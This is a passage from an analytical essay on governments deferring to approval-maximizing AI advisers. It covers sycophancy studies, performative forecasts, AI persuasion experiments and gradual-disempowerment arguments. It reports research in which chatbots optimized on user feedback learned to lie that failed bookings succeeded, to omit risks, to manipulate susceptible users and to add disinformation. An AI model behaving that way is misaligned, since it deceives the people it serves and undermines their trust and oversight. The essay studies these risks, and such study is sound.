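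In this example, deference helps both the leader and the agency because the agency no longer has to persuade the leader to accept its recommendation. This works because the agency cares about how good the project is. If the leader promised to defer to an approval-maximizing adviser, the leader would get the most popular project. Promising to defer to a sycophantic chatbot would change little, because its training rewarded it for pleasing the user, not for what gets built.

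### Courtiers and chatbots

Most measurements of sycophancy compare chatbots with people who have no reason to flatter. Cheng (2026) found that when people asked for personal advice, AI models affirmed their actions 49% more often than crowdsourced human respondents did. An earlier version of the study, Cheng (2025), covered 11 models and included two experiments with 1,604 people. Those who had discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers more highly, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

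*AI Pandering* (2026) studied whether chatbots adapt to their users' political views, which it calls "pandering". It had AI-driven personas talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. The chatbots inferred it and moved towards the persona's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different personas and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for extreme personas and, according to another version of the abstract, confrontational ones, and some heads of government are both extreme and confrontational.

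A test by the *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch seems to contradict this. He concluded that chatbots moved users towards "more moderate and expert-aligned stances", according to a critical article in UnHerd. Both results could be right, because a chatbot can concede points to a user and still leave that user more moderate than before. But both studies used language models to play the users, and real politicians may be harder to persuade.

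People can notice flattery and still trust the adviser. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants to decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot or another person, or after getting no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also more rational, trustworthy and convincing. The chatbots offered more facts and justified their recommendations more often. But donations did not differ between the groups, so people can think highly of an AI adviser without deferring to it.

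None of these studies compared chatbots with people whose careers depend on pleasing the person who asks. A president's aides may lose access, or their jobs, for bringing bad news. The president has some reason to distrust aides who object, because people who disagree with a policy sometimes want to sabotage it, but a president who punishes disloyalty will hear fewer objections. TechTarget describes a similar problem among senior executives, whose employees hold back concerns and whose advisers settle on a preferred answer beforehand. A chatbot that affirms users 50% more often than a stranger would might still be franker than these aides and employees.

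Some experimental evidence supports this more hopeful view. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a moderately sycophantic AI made people's choices less polarized overall, even though the sycophancy itself had a polarizing effect. Only 6 of the 249 experts the researchers asked had predicted both effects. The researchers suggest that people who lean towards one option tend to overlook the arguments against it, so hearing those arguments, even from a flattering adviser, can affect their choice. Using the AI also made people more accurate on tasks with objective answers.

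People may also want some disagreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose which AI adviser they would ask about a dilemma. They most often chose one that shared their reasons but reached a different decision (40% of choices), compared with 31% for one that agreed with them on both. A leader who cares about flooded households might likewise listen to an adviser who shares that concern but thinks the levy is the wrong way to help.

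The answer a leader gets depends on the question. TechTarget contrasts asking a chatbot to "explain why divestment is correct", which gives away the expected answer, with asking it to assess several options and list the evidence needed to choose. A leader who asks why voters will like the levy will probably get a list of reasons. One who asks for forecasts for both policies, with the strongest evidence against each, is more likely to learn what the public thinks. It would also help if someone else asked, from an account with no record of the leader's views.

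Aides still have one advantage over AI because they flatter in different ways. A treasurer may exaggerate the popularity of a rebate while an environment minister exaggerates the popularity of a levy, and a leader who listens to both can notice that they disagree. If both ministers ask the same chatbot what the leader wants to hear, they may bring the same forecast, and the leader could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation.

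## Can the adviser raise approval by changing opinion?

When a chatbot flatters a leader, a poll can show that its forecasts are wrong. It is harder to catch an adviser whose forecasts come true because it has changed what voters think. An AI system scored on approval can do well by finding a policy that fits voters' existing opinions or by changing those opinions, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

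### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Predictions about people often affect those people. If a video site predicts that someone will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes them more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers take that road and fill it. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this influence of a prediction on its target performativity.

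In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because people would react to any forecast they took seriously. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will match the outcome it causes.

Suppose some voters like to be on the winning side, so that support for the levy is 27% plus 0.4 times the level the government publicly forecasts. A forecast of 45% comes true, because 27 + 0.4 × 45 is 45. A forecast of 60% is wrong, because support reaches only 51%, but that is six points more than the accurate forecast produces. An adviser scored on accuracy would publish 45%, while one scored on the levy's approval would publish the highest figure that voters would believe.

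A forecast that stays in the leader's office can change voters' opinions only through what the leader then does, which usually includes promoting the policy as well as choosing it.

Suppose the adviser can divide €5 million between improving a policy, for example by exempting poor households from the levy, and sending messages about it. With either method, each additional point of approval costs more than the last. Winning *i* points through improvements costs *i*² million euros, and winning *m* points through messages costs *m*²/4 million. If the adviser could only improve the policy, €5 million would raise approval by 2.2 points. If it can use both methods, it raises approval most by spending €1 million on improvements, which adds one point, and €4 million on messages, which adds four. Approval then rises by five points instead of 2.2, but only one of those points comes from making the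 policy better.

Persuasion can also change which policy the adviser recommends. Forecast approval at the election in eighteen months was about 51% after the rebate and 45% after the levy. If explaining the engineers' report raised the levy's figure by eight points, to about 53%, the adviser would recommend the levy. If telling voters that the old banks were sound then raised the rebate's figure by eight points, to about 59%, the adviser would recommend the rebate again. The adviser's score depends only on how much each message raises approval, so it makes no difference to the score that the first message is true and the second is false.

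Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish "learning", which means predicting well in current conditions, from "steering", which means changing the conditions. A poll taken after the messages have gone out shows only the combined result of the two. A government could separate them by leaving some randomly chosen districts out of the campaign and comparing them with the rest.

The adviser's track record would be little help in telling whether its forecasts change opinion. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, however strongly the predictions affect those outcomes. A forecaster who influences outcomes may therefore seem very good at predicting them. But such forecasts can be useless. Suppose each bill is certain to pass if a forecaster says it will, certain to fail if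 the forecaster says it won't, and has an even chance if the forecaster says 50%. A forecaster who always says 50% will be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone tell which bills will pass.

### What the adviser has to control

A system that only gives a leader two approval figures has little chance to influence anyone. To change opinion, it needs some control over the wording of messages, their timing, who receives them, or which issues people are thinking about. A system that drafts the leader's messages controls their wording, and one that also sends them and records the replies may control all four.

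A model that forecasts opinion can be turned into a tool for changing it with little work. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a chatbot's reply would change a person's political opinion. They had chatbots write at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one predicted to change opinion most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9 on a 100-point scale, matching a far larger commercial model. An office with a good approval forecaster could use it in the same way to choose between drafts of a speech.

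Those experiments collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Giving people facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to people's moral values shifted opinion less than that basic instruction did.

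But the facts were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An adviser seeking approval would therefore have no particular need to lie and no reason to check its facts.

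Tailoring messages to the individual increased persuasion much less than many people feared. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Whom the adviser contacts may matter more. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots talk to 14,779 UK adults about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the chatbots that changed the most minds were not the ones that won the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly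 among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. An adviser scored on polls would therefore do best to argue with the levy's opponents, and one scored on votes might do better to urge its supporters to vote. Signing a petition takes much less effort than voting, though, and the researchers had paid people to take part.

The best evidence on control of the agenda comes from an experiment on X. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to either a chronological feed or one chosen by X's algorithm. The experiment lasted about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed it. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans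 consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following the activists they had found through it. That may also explain why an earlier study, which switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram, found no political effects. The X experiment doesn't show that the algorithm was optimized to produce these changes, and people's party loyalties stayed the same. A leader's adviser wouldn't control a feed, but it could suggest that the leader talk about household bills for a month before announcing the rebate.

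### How long persuasion lasts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 6,923 people for text conversations with chatbots or with ordinary members of the public, professional canvassers and elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI still changed people's views on UK policy by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters and 6.9 for the canvassers.

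The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. How much of a persuader's information was false had almost no bearing on whether people felt lied to.

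Most of the effect wore off. Among the 2,782 participants questioned again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

These figures give a rough idea of what an adviser could do for the levy, which trails the rebate by six points at the election. Suppose each point on the researchers' agreement scale equals a point of approval, and nobody is promoting the rebate. If the conversations happened just before the vote, the levy would need them to reach about 47% of voters to catch up. If they happened a month earlier and 40% of the effect remained, even reaching every voter would not quite close the gap. If they happened ten months earlier, reaching everyone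 would close less than a third of it. But in a race with a one-point gap, conversations with 8% of voters in the last few days would be enough.

An adviser that forecasts approval only up to election day would therefore save its messages for the final weeks. If the forecast covered ten years, a single round of persuasion would add little to approval, so the adviser would have to keep persuading people or choose a policy they liked.

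Even 8% of voters may be out of reach. The researchers paid people to talk about politics for a median of 14 minutes, and few would talk to a government chatbot that long without being paid. Opponents could use the same technology, which might cancel out much of the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI would then have a lot of influence, because they could decide which positions it argues for. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to those companies' chatbots every week.

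### Learning to change what people want

In those experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade. A system trained to win approval might learn to do so without being told. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explored this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users of a service that recommends content. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed its users' tastes towards a single point, and one that optimised only for the next click did the same to a lesser degree. The political equivalent would be a public that had come to want whatever was easiest for the government to provide. At the time, nobody had measured how often real recommenders had such effects.

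Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one test, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, by asking "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" A government that couldn't deliver flood banks could similarly raise its approval by convincing people they didn't need them.

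In another test, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as take up smoking, and gave better ratings later if they had done it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks. The researchers admit this set-up is unrealistic, because every user who made the harmful choice enjoyed the result.

They also found that a chatbot could learn to identify and manipulate susceptible users, even if only 2% of users were susceptible, while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. If an approval adviser learned to do this with voters, officials who tested it themselves would probably see nothing wrong.

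El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested election messages more directly. Two small language models wrote campaign statements based on real candidates' biographies, and 20 simulated voters chose the statements they preferred. The researchers then trained the models on the winning statements and the voters' comments:

| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contests won against its untrained version | 54.9% | 53.0% |
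| Statements containing disinformation, before and after training | 5.1% → 6.4% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Statements containing populist rhetoric, before and after training | 23.0% → 25.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% |

The increases are small, but the models became less truthful despite instructions to stay truthful. The voters were also language models. El and Zou tested one trained model's work on real people, who preferred it 56% of the time, but that test used sales pitches rather than campaign statements.

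*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the general danger "preference laundering", in which a system appears to serve people's wishes while gradually replacing them with its own objectives. Experiments so far show that training on approval can teach a model manipulative tactics, but not that a system in public use has learned to change what an electorate wants. A real electorate also gives much slower and noisier feedback than a simulated user with a thumbs-up button.

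### When leaders repeat a simulation

Opinion might also shift without any attempt to persuade. A leader could use a simulation to estimate what the public thinks and repeat the answer in speeches. Some people would then adopt the leader's view, and their answers to the next survey would match the simulation.

Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who has studied campaign technology since 1996, described this worry to Karpas in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026). She studies political elites because she thinks they help set the stories and agendas that the public thinks about. She fears that if elites use AI to learn what the public thinks and then reflect it back, the result is a shared reality with "at its core artificiality".

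Suppose 50% of people prefer the rebate but a simulation says 60%. Each time leaders repeat the simulated figure, the public moves a fifth of the way towards it. Developers then survey real people and move the simulation halfway towards the survey result:

| | Simulation says | Real opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| After one round | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| After two rounds | 54.4% | 52.8% |
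| After three rounds | 53.8% | 53.1% |
| Eventually | 53.3% | 53.3% |

After three rounds, the simulation is accurate to within a point, and its developers could reasonably be pleased with it. But public opinion has moved a third of the way toward the simulation's original estimate. If the developers never updated the simulation, and leaders kept repeating that estimate, opinion would move all the way to 60%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, because developers who check a model against data it helped create find no reason to doubt it.

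How worrying this is depends on how far people follow leaders. The best evidence that they do is Broockman and Butler's finding that legislators' letters could change constituents' minds, but those letters gave the legislator's own position, not a claim about what the public thought. A claim about public opinion might have the opposite effect. In his work on election forecasts, Simon considered both a bandwagon effect and an underdog effect, in which voters move towards the side that is behind. President Clinton's failure to win public support for his health plan also shows that the public doesn't always follow.

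On prominent issues, real polls would soon contradict the simulation. The loop is more plausible on obscure issues, which pollsters seldom ask about. Synthetic respondents also tend to be least accurate on these issues, and Chancellor Merkel's ministers were most willing to change position on them after reading a poll.

A bad poll or an unrepresentative focus group could start the same loop. But pollsters make different mistakes, while many offices might use the same few language models and repeat the same error. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale whom Karpas also interviewed, adds that language models imitate average people well but not the outliers who change other people's minds. A simulation might therefore miss the people most likely to break the loop.

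### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuading people has always been part of leadership. A leader who thinks the levy is right ought to tell voters why, rather than impose it without explanation or give up. In the terms of the pandering models, explaining the engineers' report raises *p*. A leader who convinces voters this way can do what is both right and popular. It would be good if AI helped more people understand the report.

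In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) give some help in separating this from manipulation. They argue that AI in democratic life should not distort the information people need, limit their options without their knowledge or press them towards a particular conclusion. Telling the river towns that the old banks are sound would distort information. Asking residents to choose between two sizes of rebate, without mentioning that the money could pay for flood banks, would limit their options. The rule against pressure is harder to apply because any campaign for the levy presses people towards a conclusion.

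An adviser can also mislead voters by selecting which truths to tell them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest with the debaters, the AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation. An adviser could make 37 accurate claims in favour of the rebate and never mention the river. Each claim would pass a fact-check, but the voter would still be misinformed. Disclosure doesn't solve the problem either. Research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and Enríquez and colleagues note that a system can be open about how it works and still be manipulative.

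It may be more useful to ask how the office chose the message. If a leader weighs the levy, decides it is right and then looks for the clearest way to explain it, the leader has a reason to drop a claim that turns out to be false. An approval-maximizing adviser chooses whichever combination of policy and message will get the highest approval, and would drop a false claim only if voters were likely to find out in time. When the leader defers to the adviser, the office can adopt a policy without anyone there believing it is good.

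The leader may still be pandering. Suppose the office has read the engineers' report, tells voters the old banks will hold, and then pays the rebate they ask for. This differs from ordinary pandering only in that the office helped create the demand.

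## Can people lose power to a government they approve of?

Voters can undo a bad decision at the next election only if they still have the power to. In 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argued that AI could erode that power without anybody seizing it. In the process they called gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as work and decisions pass to AI in many small steps. Each step may look sensible at the time, and the AI systems need not be hostile or seek power.

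### Why governments need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues start from a government's dependence on its citizens, who do the work, pay taxes out of their wages, and serve as soldiers, police officers and clerks. A government that treats them badly enough risks strikes, unpaid taxes and officials who won't carry out orders. This gives governments a reason to pay attention to citizens, on top of elections and laws. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could manage without people's cooperation and would have less reason to give them what they want.

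Taxes on labour are governments' largest source of revenue, as Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They borrow a formula for the most a government can raise from labour, as a share of GDP: (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and ε reflects how strongly the amount of taxable work responds to tax. If ε is 1 and capital's share is 40%, the maximum is 37.5% of GDP. If AI raised capital's share to 90%, the maximum would fall to about 9%, and the government would have to raise most of its money elsewhere, probably from the companies that own or use AI.

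Some governments already depend more on foreign buyers than on their own taxpayers, because they get most of their income from something like oil. Political scientists call these rentier states, and have published hundreds of studies on whether this kind of income harms government. Many conclude that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some kinds of corruption, while others think the evidence fits no general law and that a country's history matters more. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one. Since AI will reach many countries that have held free elections for generations, Norway might be the better guide to its effects there. But Norway still needed its people for nearly everything except the oil money, and an economy run by AI might not need them in the same way.

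Experimental evidence supports one part of the argument, that people demand more of a government that taxes them. Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a large Congolese city where the state collected property tax in a random selection of the 356 neighbourhoods. For most residents, this was the first formal tax the state had asked them to pay. Only 11.6% of owners in the taxed neighbourhoods paid, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. Yet political participation, such as attending the government's town hall meetings or submitting evaluations of its performance, rose by about five percentage points, or 31%.

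The experiment hints that people may have less reason to come to the meeting when a government sends them money than when it asks them for a levy. No approval forecast would include this drawback of the rebate. The experiment doesn't show that the government listened, or that people who are used to voting would lose interest if their taxes stopped.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, agrees with Kulveit and colleagues about where things are heading but doubts that taxes are the crucial link. In his view, ordinary people already have little influence, and it depends on what they could do if the government ignored them. They can vote, rebel, or refuse to do work that somebody has to do. AI would remove that last threat whoever pays the taxes.

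People can lose influence without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer meet their basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people have less influence relative to AI systems but may live better than before. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the state in their scenario as effective but lacking ways for citizens to take part. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review hoped that people might at least end up like housecats, living among much more powerful creatures and mostly well cared for. A poll in such a country might find that nearly everyone approved of the government, and their answers could all be sincere.

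### The case for a government that needs approval

Kulveit and colleagues fear a government that stops caring what citizens think because it no longer needs them. An approval-maximizing government looks like the opposite. A leader who defers to approval forecasts adopts no policy without first asking what citizens will think of it, and a forecast of national approval can give an unemployed person's opinion as much weight as an engineer's. Voters already don't have to work to matter. Most retired people do little paid work, yet politicians are often reluctant to cut their pensions.

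The case for following approval is stronger still if AI systems are going to make most government decisions anyway, because the alternative is an AI with some other goal. With p at 0.6, a government that follows a perfect approval forecast chooses the right policy 60% of the time. An AI whose goal had nothing to do with voters' interests would be right half the time when choosing between two policies, and far less often when choosing among thousands, since few of them would happen to suit voters. For example, an AI that maximized economic output might stop protecting the river towns once machines elsewhere produced more, whereas one that maximized approval would at least have to consider how the people in those towns would vote.

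Seeking approval should also prevent the worst outcomes. A sceptic discussing *Gradual disempowerment* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, asked what would stop a politician from winning by pointing out that everyone was starving while the state built gold statues for AI gods. An approval-maximizing adviser would have recommended that campaign long before anyone starved, because approval is a poor guide to hidden or distant harms but hunger is visible and immediate.

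### How approval and power could come apart

The loss of a right can be much less obvious than hunger. Healy and Malhotra found that disaster preparedness won presidents no detectable votes, which is good evidence that voters can fail to reward what they don't notice. They weren't studying political power, so applying their finding to it is an inference, but most people seldom use the procedures that protect them and may not notice losing them.

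Suppose a government can save each household €20 a year by replacing the tribunals that hear appeals against official decisions with an AI system. Few people appeal in any given year, so the change is mildly popular. Now suppose the adviser finds twenty such reforms, each of which adds half a point to approval and removes 5% of citizens' remaining ability to overturn a decision. No single reform would have been worth a protest, but together they raise approval by ten points and leave citizens with 36% of the ability they started with.

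An automated decision can be harder to appeal than an official's. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, observe that a court can cross-examine an official under oath, but nobody can yet confirm that the reasoning an AI displays is the reasoning it used. An AI system can also make millions of decisions, too many to review one by one, and trade secrets may keep investigators from examining the system.

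Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect public consultation to suffer too. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. With AI, one person can send an agency thousands of plausible comments at almost no cost. Agencies may then make it harder to comment, which would mostly shut out people with little time or money. An agency might also decide to use an approval forecast instead, since it covers everyone and leaves no comments to read. But residents can't use a forecast to report a problem they know about, such as a blocked culvert.

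Leaders and their staff might also lose the habit of judging policies. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research in which working with language models reduced people's mental effort and critical thinking. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) raises a similar concern about citizens, who may develop less coherent preferences if they let AI form their opinions. This evidence is about users in general, and it is still a conjecture that leaders and their staff would be affected in the same way.

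If people lost power to a government they approve of, the damage would probably start among its staff. A leader who defers to approval forecasts doesn't need the engineers' report, and a finance ministry looking for savings will eventually ask why the government pays for it. If the flood agency lost a fifth of its experienced engineers each year and didn't replace them, about one in ten would be left after ten years. A new leader could quickly stop deferring, but would have few experienced engineers to consult about the river. Voters would have had little warning, because leaders who all follow the same forecast reveal almost nothing about their own judgement.

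*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) turns this worry into a general theory. In this theory, governments chase visible crises and move their analysts from prevention to emergencies, until nobody has the expertise to challenge the AI's recommendations. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 if the government adopts some standard safeguards. These dates are misleadingly precise because they depend on the simulation's assumptions. The simulation illustrates how such a decline could work but is no evidence that one is under way.

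Deference doesn't have to do this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks at how people use AI in practice, treats deference as harmless unless it leaves people with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that aren't really their own. A transport minister who lets a forecast settle the bus timetable probably suffers neither. But a minister who can no longer tell a popular levy from a good one has lost an ability the job requires.

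Voters could also have less choice. Even without AI, according to the median voter theorem, two parties that care only about winning and know where voters stand on an issue will offer the same policy. Accurate forecasts would make that knowledge easy for every party to get. If the popular policy is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6) and both parties defer to a perfect forecaster, both always offer the popular policy, so the right one is missing from the ballot 40% of the time. If one party instead followed evidence that was right 70% of the time, the right policy would be missing only 12% of the time. Voters might well reject that party at first, but they could turn to it after a flood.

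Less accurate forecasts would cause a different problem if the parties shared them. Suppose an adviser identifies the popular policy 70% of the time. If two parties use separate advisers whose mistakes are unrelated, at least one party offers the popular policy 91% of the time. If they use the same adviser, the figure drops to 70%, and voters can't get what they want from either party when the adviser is wrong.

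The evidence for convergence is indirect. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a study in which language models produced less varied ideas than people did, and they argue that politicians, journalists and citizens who rely on a few similar models will drift towards the same defaults. But less varied ideas in text don't necessarily lead to similar party platforms. Legislators in Matsusaka's study usually followed their own ideology even when their constituents disagreed, and parties would ask their advisers about different voters. A flattering AI might even push parties apart, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concede that it is hard to predict whether models will mostly make people's views more alike or reinforce the views they already hold. Convergence seems most likely on questions where parties have no settled view to defend, such as what to do with a modest budget surplus.

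However, a new government might use the same AI adviser as the old one. The company that develops a model decides which requests it refuses and what it treats as reasonable advice, and most countries can't train a leading model. If both governments rent the same system, part of what voters wanted to get rid of remains.

A government's dependence on people's work can also make a leader accept defeat. Suppose that staying in office after losing an election would bring a leader 40 units of benefit, on an arbitrary scale, but 60 units of harm, because workers would strike, taxpayers would stop paying and some soldiers would refuse orders. The leader would leave. If AI took over nine tenths of what those people do, and the harm fell in proportion, it would be only 6 units, and a leader without scruples would stay. This weakens the comparison with retired people, whose votes count today partly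 because millions of working people would defend the election.

The example leaves out courts, habit and the leader's own principles, all of which may still restrain the leader. Research on oil states gives it some support, but no country has yet had an economy that could do without its workers, so nobody has been able to test it directly. Approval ratings wouldn't settle the matter either, because a popular leader has no reason to defy an election. While the leader remains popular, high ratings can't show whether people could still remove their government.

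### Would an honest AI raise the alarm?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the more detailed critiques, doubts that this is a separate danger. It accepts that a state may neglect citizens whose labour it no longer needs, but expects power to end up with a small group of officials, executives and owners of capital, because they would have the means and motive to keep control. It roughly guesses that extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what its users intend, is ten times more likely than everyone losing power while AI reliably does what its users intend.

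That is little comfort to voters in the river towns, who lose their influence either way, but it does change what they should worry about. If leaders stay in control, they can still choose to stop deferring to a forecast, so the concern is whether anyone else can make them stop.

The critique also argues that leaders would have truthful and extremely capable AI assistants that would warn them if they were heading for disaster. It adds that handing decisions to such systems could be good, given how selfish, closed-minded and incompetent people can be. An AI that understood the river and cared about the households beside it might indeed govern them better than most politicians. But an adviser instructed to maximize approval could follow its instructions perfectly and still recommend the rebate, and the leader would have to ask it a different question to get the warning.

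Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, would give advisers to citizens as well. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, he proposes that everyone have a capable AI representative aligned with their interests. These representatives could warn people in time to act if, for instance, voters were about to lose control of a democracy.

Such warnings might work especially well on a government that maximized approval. Suppose closing the tribunals raises approval by one point among people who notice only the saving, and lowers it by four points among people who understand what they are losing. The adviser would drop the idea once more than a fifth of voters understood, without anyone having to strike or go to court. But the same government would have an obvious motive to persuade voters to accept the closures, or to keep the warnings from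 reaching them.

Kulveit replied in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that personal representatives would help but wouldn't be enough, because states and corporations would have AI too. In his example, individuals start with 60% of the agency in the world, and corporations and states have 20% each. If AI doubles what individuals can do and multiplies what the other two can do by ten, everyone becomes more capable, but individuals' share falls to 23%. Kulveit also expects one corporation's AI systems to work together easily, while millions of personal ones would struggle to because they serve people with different goals. He concludes that people would need a state that is itself aligned with empowering them.

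It is unclear how much an unequal contest would hurt individuals. Kulveit says that researchers lack a good theory of how AIs of different strength would bargain, and that his own group had to cut almost all of its experiments on this for lack of money. One reader objected that personal representatives with shared values could coordinate far better than human negotiators do. A reader of Greenblatt's proposal was more pessimistic, arguing that a representative has nothing to bargain with if the person's labour is worth nothing, and that a government could require every representative to obey the law and then change the law itself.

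A co-author of the original paper, commenting on Mowshowitz's review, said that even fully aligned representatives might fail to solve collective action problems. He wasn't certain, and thought it depends on whether these problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. Rival parties could face such a problem if each party's AI warned that constant deference was depriving ministries of expertise. Both leaders might agree, but whichever party stopped deferring first would risk losing the next close election. Both might therefore carry on, even if a truthful adviser explained the problem to them.

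Some people may not want to be warned. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that if people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences won't supply it. If someone prefers not to make trouble, an AI can respect that preference even when doing so ends badly for them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar point in its attempt at the best case for the other side, where most people choose AIs that play down the danger and take warnings from everybody else as attacks on their status. This is fairly plausible, given that people in Cheng's experiments trusted a flattering chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Still, the warning about the tribunals had to reach only a fifth of voters, and some of them could hear it from a neighbour or a newspaper.

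### Would people fight back?

Jedlička objects on sociological grounds that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have often reinterpreted new technologies, organised against them or changed how they used them. He takes up Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through. He also thinks serious conflict could break out early, over the mere expectation of very powerful AI.

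This is a fair criticism of any forecast, including Sahoo's, in which decline continues without interruption to its end. But Jedlička uses his historical cases to illustrate what might happen, and they can't show that opposition to AI would be strong enough or come in time.

An approval-maximizing government would also be unusually good at calming people down. Protest tends to start from a grievance that people can see, and the adviser would be looking for those grievances. If a town were furious about losing its jobs to AI, the adviser might recommend a generous monthly payment to every resident. The payment could be good policy, but it would also make it harder to organise the town around its loss of influence, because most people would be reasonably content.

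On the other hand, a small movement that made the loss of influence visible would get results faster from this government than from a stubborn one. A leader who deferred to forecasts would reopen the tribunals as soon as the forecasts showed the public disapproving of the closure, whereas one who believed in closing them might keep them closed through a year of demonstrations.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people can deal with the problem as it emerges, because a slow process gives them time to understand it and AI could help them respond. That is plausible if somebody is watching the right signs, such as how many appeals succeed or whether ministries can still explain a decision without the adviser. Approval would be a bad sign to watch, because it went up every time in the example of the twenty reforms.

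### When approval slows the loss of power

The answer depends largely on what the forecasts replace. Having to please voters slows their loss of power, and may be the best protection they have left, if the government would otherwise serve a few owners of AI or let its AI pursue economic growth whatever people think of the results. But if a leader would otherwise listen to the public, read the engineers' report and then decide, deferring to the forecasts removes that human judgement without putting anything equivalent in its place.

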